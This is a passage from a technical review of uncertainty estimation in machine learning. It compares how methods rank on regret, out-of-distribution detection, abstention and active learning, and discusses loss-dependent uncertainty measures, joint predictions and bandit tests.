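
| Task compared with regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
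|---|---|---|---|
| Near OOD detection | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Far OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, two sets of training runs ranked the methods by regret with a correlation of 0.93, so unstable measurements do not explain the low values. With only fourteen methods, though, a correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the tasks may still be weakly related. On the photographs of faces, near OOD detection and regret were clearly related.

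DDU shows the sharpest contrast between OOD detection and regret. Its epistemic score measures how unusual an image's features are compared with the training data. Across the eight DCIC datasets, DDU ranked first of fifteen methods at OOD detection, with an average AUROC of 0.921, but fourteenth on regret, with a score of 0.949, close to random. This kind of score approximates the density ratio, which is ideal for detection but need not be related to regret.

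The regret ranking depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings by log-loss regret and by Brier regret have a correlation of only 0.42, and the evidential network falls from first to thirteenth. The regret ranking's correlation with OOD detection ranges from 0.04 to 0.53, depending on the loss and the choice of OOD images. This correlation can also depend on how regret is averaged over coverages. Under the Brier loss, dividing the total regret on accepted inputs by the number of all inputs, as generalised risk does with errors, raises the correlation with far OOD detection from 0.22 to 0.53.

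Normalising the regret does not fully separate the estimate from the predictor either. The evidential network had the best normalised score but the largest area under the regret-coverage curve before normalisation. One possible reason is underconfidence. Suppose all annotators call two images cats, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The regrets are 0.15 and 0.74 bits, so ranking the images by the network's confidence also ranks them correctly by regret. A network could therefore rank its regret well because most of that regret came from underconfidence.

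### Why abstention agrees with regret so often

The correlation of 0.96 between selective prediction and regret on CIFAR-10H is consistent with the objection that abstention tests reward total uncertainty, because risk and regret had a rank correlation of 0.99 across the test images. A score that ordered one well therefore also ordered the other well. According to *How many labelers do you have?* (2022), more than 80% of the images have a unanimous label. The lowest possible risk on such an image is zero, so all the risk is regret.

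This also allows a check on the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For 13 of the 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate ordered the log-loss regret at least slightly better than the epistemic estimate. For the deep ensemble, the scores were 0.450 and 0.478. The aleatoric estimate is meant to measure chance, so it should not predict error from missing knowledge better than the epistemic estimate does. The result supports the suspicion that the networks' average entropy includes some of the uncertainty caused by too little data.

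Treeversity#6, where people often disagree, gives a different picture. Paplhám and colleagues trained the networks on it twice, once with the majority label of each image and once with the full distribution of votes:

| Training labels | Share of risk that is regret | Correlation of risk and regret across images | Correlation of the two method rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 59% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
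| All votes | 23% | 0.52 | 0.25 |

A network trained on majority labels never learns that an image is ambiguous. It is often too confident on ambiguous images, so its regret is high where chance is also high. A network trained on all the votes can learn the ambiguity. Its risk on those images is still high, but little of that risk is regret.

The methods rank differently on abstention and regret. PostNet, a type of evidential network, ranked first of fifteen methods on abstention but eleventh on regret. BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, ranked seventh on abstention and first on regret. The regret rankings from separate training runs had a correlation of 0.82, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

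This separation is clear on only one dataset with stable rankings, so the evidence for it is limited. On Pig, risk and regret were about as weakly correlated across images (0.50), but the method rankings still agreed (0.81).

Pig and Treeversity#6 are also the only datasets on which Paplhám and colleagues could test whether separate estimates help with the mixed score. They measured how far each method fell short of the best achievable combinations of coverage, risk and regret, on a scale from 0 for the optimum to 1 for a random ordering. The typical method scored 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6 with the best weighted sum of its aleatoric and epistemic estimates. These gaps were only 4% and 9% smaller than with the better single estimate, even though they chose the weights on the test images, which favours the sum. The theorem establishes what a good pair of estimates could achieve,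 but current methods do not supply such a pair.

Paplhám and colleagues argue that the true reducible and irreducible parts of the error may be correlated. On CIFAR-10H the two parts had a rank correlation of 0.87, so an accurate method should report correlated estimates there. They therefore object to treating a high correlation between a method's two estimates as a sign that it has failed to separate them, as some researchers do.

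### Choosing labels by the true regret

Repeated labels also let researchers run active learning with a perfect epistemic score. Paplhám and colleagues computed the current network's true regret on every unlabelled image, labelled the images where it was highest, and retrained. On most DCIC datasets they started with 500 labelled images and added 500 in each of eight rounds. The table shows accuracy averaged over the rounds for some of the datasets. The last column shows the accuracy achieved with the best of the ordinary scores, such as entropy or margin, computed from the same kind of network.

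| Dataset | Label bought | Random choice | True regret | Best ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | Majority | 0.510 | 0.477 | 0.513 |
| Plankton | Majority | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.887 |
| Treeversity#1 | All votes | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.828 |
| Turkey | All votes | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

When each purchase revealed all the votes, choosing by true regret stayed within 3% of random choice. When it revealed only the majority label, true regret did worse than random choice in every run on six of the seven datasets. Ordinary scores beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons, so their lead is not explained by picking the best score after seeing the results.

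Expected error reduction, the ideal criterion for choosing a single label, depends on how the label changes predictions on all images, and regret at one image does not measure that. The majority labels may also have been a problem. If people split 60–40 between "cat" and "dog" and the network is 99% sure of "cat", the regret is 1.7 bits, but the majority label is "cat", which agrees with the network's prediction and does not correct its overconfidence.

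APPA-REAL is a partial exception. When each query revealed every age guess, choosing by true regret gave a lower error than random choice for all fourteen methods. For the deep ensemble, the average error was 6.32 years with random choice, 6.12 with true regret and 6.09 with its own epistemic estimate. But for ten of the fourteen methods, one of the method's own scores gave a lower error than true regret. When each query revealed only the median guess, true regret gave a lower error than the method's epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen.

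Another comparison on CIFAR-10 used one type of network in 31 sets of runs that differed only in how they chose images to label. Higher accuracy went with lower average Brier regret, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation between accuracy and how well the epistemic estimate ranked images by that regret was 0.47, and it was 0.17 under the log loss. Accuracy in active learning therefore reflects how much a score reduces regret much more than how well it identifies the images where regret is high.

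### Regret that more data would not remove

Regret differs slightly from epistemic uncertainty because it compares the model with the best conceivable predictor, which need not be of the same type. If someone fits straight lines to a curved relationship, the disagreement among the lines falls to zero as they collect more points, but some regret remains. The regret test would count this against an uncertainty estimate based on disagreement, even though the estimate would correctly reflect that more data could not reduce the remaining error. Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the effects of limited data, an unsuitable type of model and imperfect training.

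In their experiments with randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the average regret fell from 3.2 bits at 2,000 labels to 0.9 at 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images with a different procedure still had 0.5 bits. Some of that remainder might disappear with more images, and some probably reflects training on single labels, which does little to make the network reproduce human disagreement. The benchmark cannot separate these two parts. Retraining the network on nested subsets of a larger dataset would at least show how much of each image's regret goes away as labels are added.

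Paplhám and colleagues also call for new datasets with repeated labels on which risk and regret differ. Such a dataset could combine ambiguous images of common subjects with clear images of rare ones. A model trained on all the labels would have high risk but little regret on the common subjects, and most of its regret would come from the rare ones. An epistemic estimate could not succeed on this dataset just by finding the images that are hard to classify.

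## Whether one uncertainty estimate can serve every decision

Tasks may rank the same methods differently because the estimates are poor, or because each task needs a different quantity. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the quantity changes with the task, because the amount of uncertainty in a set of beliefs is defined only relative to a decision that depends on them.

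### From a decision to an amount of uncertainty

Their argument runs:

1. A prediction matters because someone will act on it without knowing the true outcome $z$.
2. A loss $\ell(a,z)$ states how bad each action $a$ would be for each outcome.
3. Given beliefs $p$ about the outcome, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.
4. The expected loss of that best action measures how uncertain the beliefs are for this decision.
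5. Different decisions have different losses, so changing the decision changes the amount of uncertainty.

In symbols, the uncertainty is

$$h(p) = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, the best action is to name the mean, and $h$ is the variance. If the action is to report probabilities and the loss is log loss, the best action is to report $p$ itself, and $h$ is the entropy. The loss therefore determines which uncertainty measure to use.

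This can matter a lot in retinopathy grading. Suppose a model assigns one eye a 50% chance of grade 3 and a 50% chance of grade 4, and another eye a 90% chance of grade 0 and a 10% chance of grade 4.

| Decision | Loss | Eye with grade 3 or 4 | Eye with grade 0 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a probability for each grade | Log | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Name the grade | 0/1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Estimate the grade as a number | Squared | 0.25 | 1.44 |
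| Refer the patient or not | 0/1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The eye that could be grade 3 or 4 has the more uncertain grade, but its referral decision is certain because both grades need a specialist. No single score can therefore rank the two eyes correctly for all four decisions.

The epistemic part depends on even more. Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in $h$ as the training data grow without limit:

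$$\text{reducible uncertainty} = h(p_n) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p_\infty)\big],$$

where $p_n$ stands for the model's beliefs after $n$ examples. The result depends on the loss, on how the model learns, and on which data will arrive. A clinic that keeps collecting photographs from one camera may never remove its uncertainty about photographs from another.

Under the log loss, mutual information estimates how much more data would reduce the expected loss, but the estimate can be far off. Suppose a model initially treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Its entropy for the next toss is 1 bit, and its mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the coin always lands heads, learning from unlimited tosses would reduce the expected loss by 1 bit, while if the coin is fair, it would not reduce the loss at all.

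Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations with models simple enough for exact inference. Mutual information was closer to the amount the next observation would reveal about the parameters than to the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty. In their active learning experiments, selecting labels by mutual information worked better than selecting them by entropy, although entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall. A score can therefore reduce the number of labels needed and still be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove.

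The hardest premise to satisfy is that someone can state the loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues admit that the loss can be hard to know, and a company that releases a general-purpose classifier cannot list its users' decisions in advance.

### Scores built from the task's loss

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026) define separate total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty scores for each loss. The epistemic score is the expected regret under that loss. They tested the log, Brier and 0/1 versions on three tasks.

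For abstention, they prove that, as in Chow's analysis, the best order puts the inputs with the lowest expected loss first. The model's estimate of that expected loss is its total uncertainty under the same loss function, so the best score should be total uncertainty computed with the loss function the user cares about.

They checked this with a random forest that predicts a location's forest type from map data. The table shows the area under the loss curve for three total-uncertainty scores, averaged over three runs (lower is better).

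| Loss the user cares about | Log score | Brier score | 0/1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| 0/1 | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

Matching the loss clearly helped only in the bottom row. Across six comparisons, including those on a second dataset of poker hands, the matching score was best in three and never trailed by more than 0.002, which is well within the variation between runs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, an earlier version of the work, that the choice cannot matter with two classes because all three scores then rank inputs identically. Choosing the wrong part of the uncertainty worsened results more than choosing the wrong loss. Under the 0/1 loss, abstaining by mutual information gave an area of 0.276 on the forest data.

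For the other two tasks, Hofman and colleagues compared only epistemic scores. Two inputs show how these can differ:

| Probabilities from two models | Mutual information | 0/1 epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 bits | 0 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.007 bits | 0.05 |

The 0/1 score is zero whenever the models agree on the most probable class, no matter how much their confidence differs. Mutual information also depends on differences in confidence, which may be why it was best at detecting images from outside the training data. For an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.868 for the Brier version and 0.776 for the 0/1 version. It also scored highest when the familiar data were ImageNet or food photographs.

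In active learning, the order reversed. With Monte Carlo dropout, using the 0/1 score to choose which images to label gave the lowest error on MNIST and on several sets of medical images. Hofman and colleagues explain that a label is most useful where plausible models disagree about the answer itself.

The evidence for matching scores to tasks is weaker here than for abstention. No theorem predicted either winner, and the explanations came after the results. The active learning comparison also left out random choice and total uncertainty, which did as well as or better than epistemic scores in the *probly* benchmark. The 0/1 score is positive only where models predict different classes, so it may work partly by picking inputs near class boundaries, as margin sampling does.

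### How rankings change between tasks

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 whole methods on ImageNet instead of comparing scores. For methods that produce several predictions per image, they tried up to 14 ways of combining these into one score and used the best for each task.

Mahalanobis distance was best at separating corrupted images from ordinary ones but worst at both detecting errors and abstaining. Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on corruptions of the strength used in the test, and its advantage in separating the images disappeared at the next strength. Two evidential methods were best at detecting errors but fell behind a plain network at abstention because their classifications were less accurate.

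Across methods and scores, performance at detecting errors correlated at −0.25 with performance at detecting corrupted images and at only 0.36 with performance at abstention. Abstention performance correlated much more strongly with accuracy, at 0.82, so some of the disagreement between tasks reflects how accurate the classifiers are rather than how good their uncertainty estimates are.

The ranking of methods also changed between datasets when the task stayed the same. For nine of 13 tasks, the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was below 0.5. A method's fall from first to last on a new task therefore does not by itself show that the two tasks need different quantities.

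### What a second toss reveals

The tests so far score one prediction at a time. A joint prediction gives probabilities for several outcomes together, which can separate ignorance from chance. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. The player knows that one coin is fair. The other always lands the same way, but the player does not know which way and considers both equally likely.

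| Outcome | Fair coin | Coin that always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One head and one tail | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

One toss of the unknown coin cannot show whether a forecaster understood it. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin is fair and one who knows that it always lands the same way, but not which way, both give heads a probability of 0.5, so both have a log loss of 1 bit after the first toss. After two heads, the mistaken forecaster's total loss is 2 bits, while the other's is still 1 bit because the first toss made them certain of the second.

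*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies this to pairs of labels for the same image, which requires a second label. But joint predictions can also cover different inputs with one label each. For $M$ models and $\tau$ inputs, the joint prediction is

$$\hat p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_m(y_t \mid x_t).$$

Suppose one of two models gives two similar scans a probability of 0.99 each, and the other gives both 0.01. Together, the models give a 98% probability that the two labels will match. This prediction can be checked on an ordinary test set, which has a label for each scan. Checking pairs in this way partly gets around the limit of one label per input, but only where the predictions for different inputs vary together from model to model.

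Osband and colleagues used randomly generated networks to create two-class problems with known outcome probabilities. They measured how far each method's predictions were from the true probabilities, for single labels and for ten labels jointly.

| Method | Accuracy | Error, one label | Error, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
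| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Deep ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods had almost the same accuracy and single-label error. When error was measured on ten labels at once, the deep ensemble was barely better than a single network, which provides no measure of disagreement between networks. Prior functions, which add a different fixed random function to each network in the ensemble, cut the error by a quarter. Langevin sampling, which approaches exact Bayesian inference given enough computation, had the lowest error but took orders of magnitude longer than the other methods.

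The inputs in these problems had only two features. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) extends the test to real data with many features by scoring joint predictions at random pairs of inputs. Methods again differed much more in joint predictions than in single ones, and results on the simulated problems predicted results on real data well.

### Why repeated decisions test more

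In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the chosen arm. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes one with $K$ arms. Every arm but one gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the player knows this. The remaining arm either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the two cases are equally likely.

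Each arm has an expected reward of 0.5 and a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so single predictions give no reason to prefer any of them. The best plan is to try the unknown arm first, keep it if it pays, and otherwise switch. Over $T$ rounds this earns an expected

$$\tfrac12 T + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(T-1) = 0.75\,T - 0.25,$$

while staying with the known arms earns $0.5\,T$. With one round, both plans earn 0.5. With 100 rounds, they earn 74.75 and 50. Knowing which arm has epistemic uncertainty is worthless for a single choice, but valuable when later choices can use what the player learns.

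A single decision can also depend on joint predictions if its success depends on several outcomes together. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films and wants the user to enjoy at least one, but does not know which of two types the user is. Choosing the two films with the highest individual probabilities of being enjoyed, 0.62 each, leaves a chance of more than 10% that the user likes neither. Choosing one film for each type is almost certain to succeed, even though each film's probability is only 0.5.

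Osband and colleagues tested the link with trained networks on bandits with 1,000 arms, each described by 50 features. The player used Thompson sampling, which draws one model at random from the posterior, chooses the arm for which that model predicts the highest reward, and updates the posterior after each reward. The reward lost over 50,000 rounds correlated strongly with a method's error on ten labels, but not significantly with its error on one.

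The bandit test included only six methods, since Langevin sampling was too slow, and all six used the same rule for choosing arms. Bandit results are also only indirect evidence about the size of an uncertainty estimate. If the estimate is somewhat too high, the player explores longer than necessary, which may lower the total reward only slightly over so many rounds.

### The case for a single good posterior

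In the retinopathy table, all four amounts of uncertainty for each eye come from the same beliefs. An opponent of the task-specific view can therefore argue that a single posterior over models serves every decision. Entropy, mutual information, the 0/1 score, EPIG and joint predictions are all calculated from that posterior, and the decision determines only which calculation to use. On this view, a good posterior should do well on every task, and a method that does well on only one may have a bad posterior that a well-chosen score conceals.

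A theorem by Wen and colleagues comes closest to proving this. Take any decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $\tau$ outcomes. Let $d$ be the expected divergence, in nats, of a method's joint prediction from that of the exact posterior. Someone who chooses the best action according to the method loses at most

$$\sqrt{2d}$$

in expected reward, compared with someone who has the exact posterior. If $d$ is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1, whatever the decision. Once $d$ reaches 0.5 the guarantee is empty, because no one can lose more than 1. Nobody can compute $d$ for a large network either, although the ordinary log loss of joint predictions ranks methods in the same order.

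The worry about concealment also has some support. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that their gains depend on reasonably faithful posteriors. In experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, the score that best detected corrupted images often did not measure disagreement. A method could therefore rank highly on a test of epistemic uncertainty even if its models' disagreement were uninformative.

A good posterior does not necessarily suit every task. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends on how common an input is in each dataset. A posterior over labels does not contain that information, so even an exact posterior could fail at this task. An exact posterior is also best only on average over the possibilities that the prior allows, and a wrong prior can make it do badly on any task.

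Using one estimate for every decision is difficult in practice because accurate posteriors take a lot of computation. A user who only needs a model to abstain gains little from Langevin sampling if a single network predicts individual labels almost as well. As long as every posterior that is practical to compute is approximate, methods will be accurate in different respects, and the best one may still depend on the decision.

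### Evidence that could decide between the views

Existing comparisons cannot settle the matter. Paplhám and colleagues scored each method by its epistemic estimate on every task, so the weak correlations they found between OOD detection and regret could come from using the wrong score as well as from poor posteriors. Mucsányi and colleagues picked scores by their results. A fairer test would fix the scores in advance:

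1. Generate problems like those in *The Neural Testbed*, small enough for a nearly exact posterior.
2. For each method, compute the score that theory prescribes for each task, such as total uncertainty under the user's loss for abstention and EPIG for choosing labels, and use Thompson sampling for bandits.
3. Use the same predictor for every method in the abstention and labelling tests, so that only the uncertainty estimates differ.
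4. Compare the rankings of the methods across tasks, and with their errors on joint predictions.

If one good posterior is enough, the rankings should largely agree across tasks, methods with better joint predictions should do better on every task, and the nearly exact posterior should always be at or near the top. If the rankings still differ, and improving a method's joint predictions helps on some tasks and hurts on others, users would be right to choose a method for each decision.

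A simpler experiment would work on real data. Researchers could take a deep ensemble and shuffle the predictions among its networks, separately at each input. The averaged prediction, total uncertainty and mutual information at every input would stay the same, so abstention and OOD detection with these scores would give identical results, and BALD would choose the same input to label next. But the shuffling would remove the links between predictions at different inputs. If two networks had consistently disagreed about a group of similar scans, their shuffled predictions would no longer be consistent from one scan to the next.

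A posterior can therefore do well on those three tests and still be useless for computing EPIG, choosing a varied batch or playing a bandit. If shuffling also had little effect on these other tasks, that would mean the ensemble's joint predictions contained little useful information before shuffling. The near tie between the deep ensemble and the single network on ten labels suggests this could happen.
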